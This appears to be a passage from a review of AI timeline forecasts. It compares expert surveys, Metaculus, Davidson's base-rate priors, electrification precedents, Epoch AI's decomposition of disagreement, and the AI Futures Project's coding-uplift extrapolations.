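A question in LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, had a more serious problem. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at that time. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, although the question had asked for a share of the panel, not a probability.

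The probability a panellist gives to rapid progress differs from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. Another panellist might reach the same figure with a much higher probability of rapid progress and less confidence that the panel would recognise it.

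Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and within weeks the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The rewording did not fix the data, because at least one superforecaster had answered as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably had too. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described impressive AI, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. This may have made fast progress look normal.

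The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them and score the forecasts, even if people still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The AGI question in wave eight can be scored in the same way, and it asks for a real probability, that of a majority vote. Still, each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. If panellists expect their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI, the date of 2050 is later than the one they would give for AGI itself.

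### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can enter and revise a forecast, and the site combines the forecasts into a running estimate. The written criteria for its best-known AGI question require a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming. The model car makes the date depend partly on robotics, unlike LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work. But a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to replace most professionals.

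The forecasters' median estimate was 2039 in 2023, 2031 in January 2025 and 2033 in February 2026. They can update it within hours of a new result, faster than any survey can. But they choose whether to take part, and the most active are likely to be people with a strong interest in AI.

### The receding horizon

Platt's law, the joke that AI is always thirty years away, has some basis. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and found that over a third of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern. If forecasters always put AI the same number of years away, their predicted dates should become one year later with each year that passes.

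Surveys offer a better test than a collection of published predictions, because people who expect AI in 80 years seldom write articles about it. The earliest survey was in 1972, when most of the people Donald Michie polled at a lecture series in London thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of 2040 from 170 respondents surveyed forty years after Michie's poll, over 40% of whom came from groups with a special interest in AGI. The table adds the surveys by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Grace and colleagues, and LEAP.

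| Survey year | Target | Median years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Human-level AI | 50 or more |
| 2012 | Machines that can do most professions | 28 |
| 2016 | HLMI | 45 |
| 2018 | AI that can do 99% of paid human tasks | 50 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 37 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 24 |
| 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition, if before 2100 | 24 |

The three HLMI surveys used the same definition, and their forecasts went from 45 years away to 24 in seven years. The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. The Metaculus forecast also went from 16 years away in 2023 to about seven in early 2026. The two figures of 24 years in the last rows are from forecasts made three years apart, and both fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But the respondents and targets are different, so we can't tell from these rows whether anybody postponed a date.

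### Opinion and the other methods

Survey respondents base their opinions partly on the evidence that other methods use. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they entered it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years they gave for high-level machine intelligence when asked directly. Many of them may have been informally extrapolating trends.

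A clearer case came this autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes many other people reconsidering their timelines because of the same report. A survey of these people in December would have produced a median that looked like new support for METR's estimate but was partly a product of it. LEAP's forecast of 2050 dates from May and reflects none of this. AI progress has overtaken the panel's forecasts before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for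 2030 on a hard programming benchmark as 33%. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

Shared sources also limit what a large sample can achieve. If n people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey are worth about five independent forecasters, and so are LEAP's 300 or so experts. Nobody knows the true correlation, but everyone who answers has seen the same models and many have seen the same charts. The narrow confidence interval that Grace and colleagues drew around their average curve measures how precisely they know researchers' average opinion. It could shrink to nothing without making 2047 any more likely to be right.

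Surveys still contain information that the other methods lack. Experts can judge whether a benchmark resembles real work or whether a trend depends on something that is about to run out, and the spread of their answers shows how little the public evidence settles. A forecaster who wants to combine a survey with METR's curve or a compute estimate needs to know how much the respondents already relied on those sources. A median date alone doesn't show this, but written reasons help, and LEAP collected 1.7 million words of them in its first three waves.

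## Reference classes: counting past cases

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecasts AGI mainly from past cases. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether they have built AGI yet, but unlike a survey respondent, never hears what the latest models can do. Davidson's central estimate was that, at the start of 2021, this person should have given AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036.

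### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to get such a number is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose we have seen the sun rise on each of N days and know nothing else about it. Laplace assumed that, before the first day, the probability of a sunrise was equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the sun rises tomorrow is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

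Each year of AGI research counts as a trial, and by 2020 there had been 64 failed trials. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. People who start an ambitious research project know that it will probably take much longer than that. Laplace's rule lowers the probability only as failures accumulate, so the early optimism still inflates the forecast 64 years later. The 91% figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. It would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

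Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose p, the probability of success in the first year. If b = 1/p − 1, then b is the number of imaginary failures that the forecaster starts with, alongside one imaginary success. After n real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (b + n) ÷ (b + n + 1). When we multiply m of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves (b + n) ÷ (b + n + m). The chance of success within m more years is therefore

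m ÷ (b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where b = 1. Davidson prefers a p of about 1/300, which makes b = 299 and implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. The chance of success from 2020 to 2036 is then 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

| First-year probability | Chance of AGI, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI, 2026–2036 | Median year, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 2097 |
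| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |

Starting in 2026 gives n = 70 and m = 10. At 1/300, the estimate falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because the forecast covers ten years instead of sixteen. The six extra failures lower the chance for a single year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Over those six years, AI went from GPT-3 to models that complete 16-hour programming tasks, but the formula lowers the chance by the same amount as it would if there had been no progress.

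Each year without AGI also moves the median date two years later, twice as fast as in Platt's law. This is because the median is always b + n years away, and n grows by one every year.

### Counting researchers or compute

A calendar year is a crude unit when the amount of research is growing, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one trial. He chose the probability per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI publications had been growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half years of average growth. The chance of AGI from 2020 to 2036 becomes 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The extra trials raise the forecast, even though they also add past failures, because b stays at 299.

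A third version counts each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson assumed that one doubling of research effort is equivalent to about five doublings of compute, based on the study of image classifiers that Cotra also used. The chance by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. After averaging in three estimates based on biology, he settled on 15%. He gave half the weight in that average to versions that start counting only once developers could afford about as much computation as a brain performs, which removes most of the past failures.

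The $100 million assumption implied that the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold by 2036. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, that would take six years. If the same growth continued from 2026 to 2036, Davidson's compute version would put the chance of AGI in those ten years at about 10%, roughly four times the result from counting years. This version therefore responds to the investment boom, but only through the size of training runs, so a large run that failed would raise the estimate as much as one that produced a breakthrough.

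Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the hypotheses that had given the highest probability to AGI not arriving by 2020. This produced the central estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036 and aggressive ones 18%. He also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, as it now has.

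### Where the first-year probability comes from

The first-year probability affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. The last column shows the result of the calendar-year formula for each class.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-year probability | Chance of AGI, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
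| Technologies that transform work and society | Two so far in history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with less than one success expected every 20 years | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 open ones each year | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, since building AGI is an explicit aim of AI research. But his 11 examples are all successes. A field whose researchers pursued its main goal for 200 years and then gave up is much less likely to come to mind, so he also made a cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, collected by AI Impacts, but he thinks they resemble AGI least.

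The third class is a check on the method. A commenter on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for ageing. If we gave each of these a generous first-year probability, we would expect a transformative technology every few years, but they have never arrived that often. Davidson agrees in principle but puts little trust in the exact limit he sets on that probability, because it depends on how many such projects he counts.

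### Electrification as a precedent

Other forecasters use precedents without a formula. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit.

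Their main precedent is electrification. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, electric motors date from the 1880s, but factories became more productive only in the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign the factories. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* recounts that the economic historian Paul David used the same history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Steam took even longer. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall growth.

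To get a date from electrification, we have to decide which AI corresponds to the motors of the 1880s. A forty-year lag ends in 2062 if we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but it hasn't begun if we count from AGI, which nobody has built yet. Narayanan and Kapoor don't choose a starting point. They present their account as the median outcome and don't try to attach probabilities to it.

The precedent also doesn't conflict with an early date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, and Davidson forecasts the first (capability), while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast the last (social change).

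Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) while launching a research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed at which people and organisations change will matter more. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off, but the three now plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, though in their first test expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

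Kapoor and colleagues also argue that institutions can shorten the delays. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how to make trials faster. If society can reform whatever slows adoption, the lag for AI depends partly on what governments and companies decide to do, which makes a forty-year lag less reliable as a forecast.

### Every case belongs to many classes

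Critics doubt that AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscles, people could work with their brains instead, but they may have nothing to move on to once machines replace brains too. The lag may also be shorter for AI. Engineers and managers had to work out how to redesign factories for electricity, while a sufficiently capable AI could do some of that work itself. It would still have to wait for construction crews and regulators.

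Even among ordinary technologies, the choice of class matters. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI to the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity until everybody had one, and then growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. Generative AI shares features with all three.

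An insurer can estimate a man's chance of dying this year from the records of men his age, of smokers or of marathon runners. If he smokes and runs marathons, the three sets of records give different estimates, and nothing in them shows which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class, such as marathon runners his age who smoke, is more relevant but contains fewer people. For AGI, the narrowest class contains no completed cases.

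Davidson's reviewers proposed several other classes. One was the time from the idea of a technology to its realisation, for which they gave two examples. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which suggests a first-year probability of 1/100. Flight took over 2,000 years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests less than 1/2000. The resulting chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 is 5.6% based on computers and under 0.5% based on flight, so two examples from the same class give estimates more than ten times apart.

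The starting date raises the same problem. If AI research continues an ancient effort to automate work, the failures go back thousands of years. Starting in 5000 BC lowers Davidson's 4.2% to 0.2%. He thinks this gives the early years too much weight, because technology advanced much more slowly in most of them. When he weights each year by the amount of technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as 139 trials and the estimate is 3.1%.

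### What a base rate can do

People often call this kind of forecast "the outside view", a label Epoch AI applies to three very different models. Davidson's, which Epoch's staff trusted most, counts failed trials. Another extends Hanson's work on growth modes and counts doublings of the economy. The third estimates what fraction of the necessary insights AI researchers already have, then extrapolates the rate of major discoveries since 1945, which gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2100. This model depends on an estimate of how far AI research has come, which Davidson deliberately excludes. Extending METR's curve could also count as an outside view, since it requires no theory of how AI improves, and it gives much earlier dates. Anyone who claims that the outside view favours late dates should therefore say what they counted.

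Another objection is that research doesn't consist of trials. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because there was no clear first trial that could have a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that this has little effect on his results. He tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that early success is very unlikely. Keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, he found that requiring two achievements raised the estimated chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

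Those results are close together only because the model includes no information about how many requirements remain. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule to each of three requirements that were all still unmet, the estimated chance by 2036 fell from 20% to 0.8%. Information about researchers' progress can therefore affect the estimate far more than the base rate does, but this method excludes it by design.

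The best defence of base rates is that they are a starting point, as Davidson intended his to be. They help answer a common argument for late dates, that researchers have tried for decades and failed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, then 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. So a sceptic who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must either have expected from the outset that it would take centuries or have had other evidence.

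A base rate also shows how strong the evidence for an early date must be. A chance of 4.6% means odds of about 21 to 1 against. To reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely. Progress since 2020 might be strong enough evidence, because few people who expected AGI to take centuries would have predicted today's models. But counting past cases can't measure its strength, so forecasters have to judge that from capability trends, compute or expert opinion.

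## How far published estimates differ by method, target, date and forecaster

Davidson's calendar-year formula can put the median date for AGI as late as 2395, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to make a company's human researchers unnecessary in 2027. These forecasts differ in their methods, their targets and the evidence their makers draw on.

### Dividing up the spread

Suppose a forecaster can't decide which method to trust and picks one at random. Let T be the year when AI arrives and M the method she picks. Her uncertainty then has two parts, which the law of total variance separates:

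Var(T) = E[Var(T|M)] + Var(E[T|M])

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right is the average variance of the methods' own distributions (the spread within methods), and the second is the variance of their mean dates (the spread between methods). Suppose one method has a mean of 2035 and another a mean of 2055, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The variance within methods is 15² = 225 and the variance between them is 10² = 100, so the choice of method accounts for 31% of the total variance. Although the means are 20 years apart, most of her uncertainty would remain if she learned which method was right.

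We can't do this calculation in years for most published timelines. Cotra's model includes a 10% chance that none of its anchors is enough, so it has no mean date. In Davidson's calendar-year formula, the chance of still having no AGI falls so slowly that the mean waiting time is infinite. Medians help little in the set of ten estimates below, where some are later than 2100 and one is later than 3000. Even if we enter those as exactly 2100 and 3000, the latest median accounts for nine-tenths of the variance.

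The probability of AI by a fixed year is a better unit, because it always lies between 0 and 1. If p is one estimate's probability of AI by 2050, and p̄ is the average of p across estimates, the law becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether AI will arrive by 2050. An estimate's own uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The last term measures how much the estimates disagree.

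### Ten estimates from January 2023

Epoch AI reviewed ten estimates in January 2023. Five came from explicit models, which it divided into inside-view and outside-view, and five came from people's judgment. One of the judgment-based estimates came from Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year.

| Estimate | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
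|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside-view model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside-view model | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside-view model | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Growth-mode transitions | Outside-view model | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of insights | Outside-view model | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
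| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Cotra's own forecast, 2022 | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's own forecast, 2021 | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |

The whole-brain-emulation model forecasts when people will be able to run a copy of a human brain as software. It estimates separate dates for the hardware, the funding, the brain scans and the neuroscience, and takes the latest of the four.

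The ten probabilities for 2050 average 36.6%, so the total uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.366 × 0.634 = 0.232. Of this, 0.188 (81%) is the average of p(1 − p), the uncertainty within each estimate p, and 0.044 (19%) is the variance of p, which reflects disagreement between the estimates. Someone who knew that Samotsvety's estimate was the right one would still face a 40% chance of no AGI by 2050.

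The average p is 36% for the inside-view models, 9% for the outside-view models and 53% for the judgments. Differences between these averages account for 84% of the variance of p, compared with an average of 22% if the ten entries were sorted at random into groups of the same sizes. So if the three groups count as methods, method accounts for most of the disagreement but only about a sixth of the total uncertainty.

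Which groups disagree depends on the year. For 2030, the inside-view and outside-view models both give average probabilities between 4% and 5%, while the judgments average 22%. For 2100, the inside-view models and the judgments both average a little over 80%, while the outside-view models average 19%. Excluding the three outside-view models reduces the standard deviation of p for 2050 from 21 percentage points to 13.

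I would not lean hard on the 84%.

The calculation uses only ten entries, and its groups don't match the five methods. Biological anchors and growth models have one entry each, and trend extrapolation has none, because METR published its first time horizons only in 2025. Sorting strictly by method would make the result less reliable, because a group of one has no internal spread, so its whole distance from the average would count as an effect of method.

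The entries also depend on one another. Four of the ten came from people at Open Philanthropy: Cotra's model, Davidson's priors, and the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. Cotra's forecast is an update of her model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table. Samotsvety adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, and some of its members still gave Davidson's priors substantial weight.

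Where a forecaster had not given a probability for one of the three years, Epoch AI's reviewers estimated it by fitting a gamma distribution to the available figures. Karnofsky, for example, had said only that the chance was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The reviewers fitted a curve to only the last two figures, which gave 24% by 2030. They warned that this curve probably misses important parts of what Karnofsky believed.

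### What the weights do

Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgment by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The weights add up to one within each half of the table, so a model's weight isn't comparable with a judgment's.

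With the staff's average weights, the combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 was 27% for the models and 57% for the judgments, and the median years were 2089 and 2045. The staff weighted the models very differently. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Depending on whose weights are used, the five models' combined probability by 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%. The range for the five judgments is only 54% to 59%, because the judgments themselves were closer together.

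So eight colleagues using the same five models could differ by 25 points just because they weighted the models differently. Epoch AI cautions against reading the weights as exact beliefs, or the averages as the team's overall timelines. It also could not tell why the forecasters' judgments came out earlier than most of the models' estimates. The forecasters may have rejected the models' methods, or accepted them and used different inputs.

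### Changing the target

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave, on average, just over a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2050, and about a 20% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) by then. That gap of over 30 percentage points is nearly as large as the 36-point gap between the biological anchors and semi-informative priors estimates.

The gap between the two targets depends on which part of the distribution we compare. The 50% dates, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, but the 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. The difference in target would therefore matter little to somebody preparing for an early arrival, while somebody quoting medians would think the two groups of researchers disagreed greatly.

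It is debatable whether this gap measures a change of target at all, since the two definitions describe nearly the same event and the order of the questions may explain much of it. A forecasting tournament in 2022 offers targets that differ more clearly. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports three results for superforecasters:

- a median date of 2060 for an AI that passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a classic Atari game
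- a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly
- a 3.8% chance by 2070 of a year in which world output grows by more than 15%

The first answer implies a chance of at least 50% by 2070, so moving to the second target lowers it by 37 points or more. The last two come from a post-tournament survey that more superforecasters answered and that offered no reward for accuracy. Those who took part in both had also given 2060 for the first target. Their answers about growth are inconsistent, however, because the same survey gave a 3% chance of such a year by 2100, which can't be less likely than one by 2070.

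Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They judged this from published work rather than measuring it. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

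When Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap, they mistakenly describe HLMI as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. The survey's definition requires machines to beat people at every task. The mistake makes the gap look like the result of a much easier target. Their broader conclusion still seems right, because people disagreed about a single, fixed target in both the tournament and Samotsvety's forecasts.

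### Letting time pass

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The chance they gave it of arriving by 2050 rose from 40%, by Epoch AI's figures, to just over 50%. The surveys were about fourteen months apart and used the same question and method.

The Metaculus forecast moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that its median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with the same width in both years, estimated from the 25% and 50% dates in the 2026 forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 rose from about a third to over 80%. This conversion is rough, but a rise of around 50 percentage points is close to the largest gap between any two of Epoch AI's ten entries, the 55 points between Metaculus and the two lowest models.

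Later surveys don't always produce earlier dates. The researchers' median estimate for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2138 in the 2016 survey and 2164 in the 2022 survey. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of that change may be noise.

### Changing the forecaster

At Epoch AI's request, eight members of Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023 to discuss when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Although they shared a target, a date and a discussion, and all relied on judgment, their probabilities that this would happen by 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%, and their median dates from 2034 to 2060. The standard deviation of the probabilities was about 10 percentage points, half that of Epoch AI's ten entries.

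Differences between groups can be larger. The tournament asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster said 20.5% and the median AI expert 46%. Only five AI experts answered, but a wider group of 12 to 15 experts gave almost the same figure. Over four months of exchanging arguments, with prizes for good ones, the spread of opinion fell by 42% among the superforecasters and roughly tripled among the AI experts, although in a group of five the spread can triple because one person changes their mind.

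Forecasters with excellent track records also disagree. The average forecast for 2050 among Samotsvety's members was 63%, three times the superforecasters' figure. But the two groups answered different questions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the three months between their forecasts.

| What changes | Comparison | Chance by 2050 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Biological anchors and semi-informative priors | 47% and 11% | 36 |
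| Target | HLMI and FAOL, 2023 survey | Just over 50% and about 20% | Over 30 |
| Date | HLMI, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 40% and just over 50% | Over 10 |
| Date | Metaculus, 2020 and 2026 | About a third and over 80% | About 50 |
| Forecaster | Highest and lowest of Samotsvety's eight | 75% and 44% | 31 |
| Forecaster | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 46% and 20.5% | 25.5 |

Most of these gaps are of similar size, so the published estimates give no reason to single out method as the main cause. But some rows compare more extreme estimates than others. The Samotsvety row compares the lowest and highest forecasts in a group, while the tournament row compares two medians. Six years is also a long time in AI. And because the gaps overlap, we can't add them up to work out each one's share of the total.

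### Why the causes are tangled

Different methods forecast different targets. Growth models forecast growth, the emulation model forecasts emulation, and prediction platforms need questions that somebody can eventually settle, which usually means narrower targets than surveys can use. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier. Comparing Metaculus with a survey therefore means comparing different targets as well as different methods.

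The estimates were also made at different times. Cotra's model is from 2020 and Davidson's priors are from 2021, while four of the five judgments in Epoch AI's table are from 2022 or January 2023. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose from 47% in the model to 60% in her update two years later, so part of the gap between models and judgments is probably due to their age. Her two figures aren't fully comparable, though, because she had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

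Forecasters also choose methods that suit what they already expect. A researcher who thinks today's techniques will reach AGI with enough computing power has good reason to build a compute-based model. One who thinks AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs has good reason to prefer base rates, since no current trend shows how long those breakthroughs will take. Each researcher's belief about current techniques influences both the method and the date. If they swapped methods, their dates might change very little, because each could choose parameters or adjust the result to match that belief.

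The methods also differ in the evidence they use. Davidson imagines a forecaster who doesn't know what the latest models can do, while Samotsvety's members had used them extensively. The 49-point gap between their probabilities for 2050 therefore comes from different information as well as different rules. Whether to call that an effect of method depends on the question. For someone choosing a method, the evidence it excludes is part of the choice. But an explanation of why two well-informed people disagree should mention that both have seen the same models and only one uses them as evidence.

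Samotsvety's change of mind involves almost all of these causes. The team had previously given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, but in January 2023 six of the eight members put their median before then. Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a general move from outside-view models to inside-view ones. Samotsvety describes such a move, towards imagining AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it down, such as a war over Taiwan. But the team also mentions more time to think, experience with the newest systems and news that Microsoft might invest billions more in OpenAI. The new method may have produced the earlier dates, or the forecasters may have concluded from the new systems that AGI was closer and that base rates were a poor guide.

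## Comparisons that hold the evidence or the method fixed

Samotsvety's forecasters changed their method and saw new evidence in the same months, so we can't tell which one moved their dates. A proper test would change one and keep the other the same. Nobody seems to have run one on AI timelines, but some published forecasts come close by accident.

### One team, three extrapolations

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, one each from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The three dates were close together, which surprised the team.

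A coding uplift of 1 means that engineers work no faster with AI than without it, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus one and assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

months to target = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. Counting from mid-August gives May 2028, which is also the date the team's online calculator gives. The table changes one input at a time.

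| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

These dates span 31 months, so a forecaster who has already chosen the uplift method can still change the forecast date by much more than this team did by switching methods.

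The present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound comes from an experiment by METR (2026) on open-source developers. AI cut task time by 4% for newly recruited developers and by 18% for returning ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most. Anthropic's figure of 4 comes from employees' estimates of their own speed-up, a kind of estimate that METR has found unreliable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

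There is even less data on the doubling time. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

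A survey by METR (2026) would support an even longer doubling time. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027. The past figures imply a doubling time of about seven months, and the forecast implies about 20. If we treat value as a stand-in for coding speed and start from March 2026, the formula gives August 2028 with the seven-month doubling time and June 2033 with the 20-month one.

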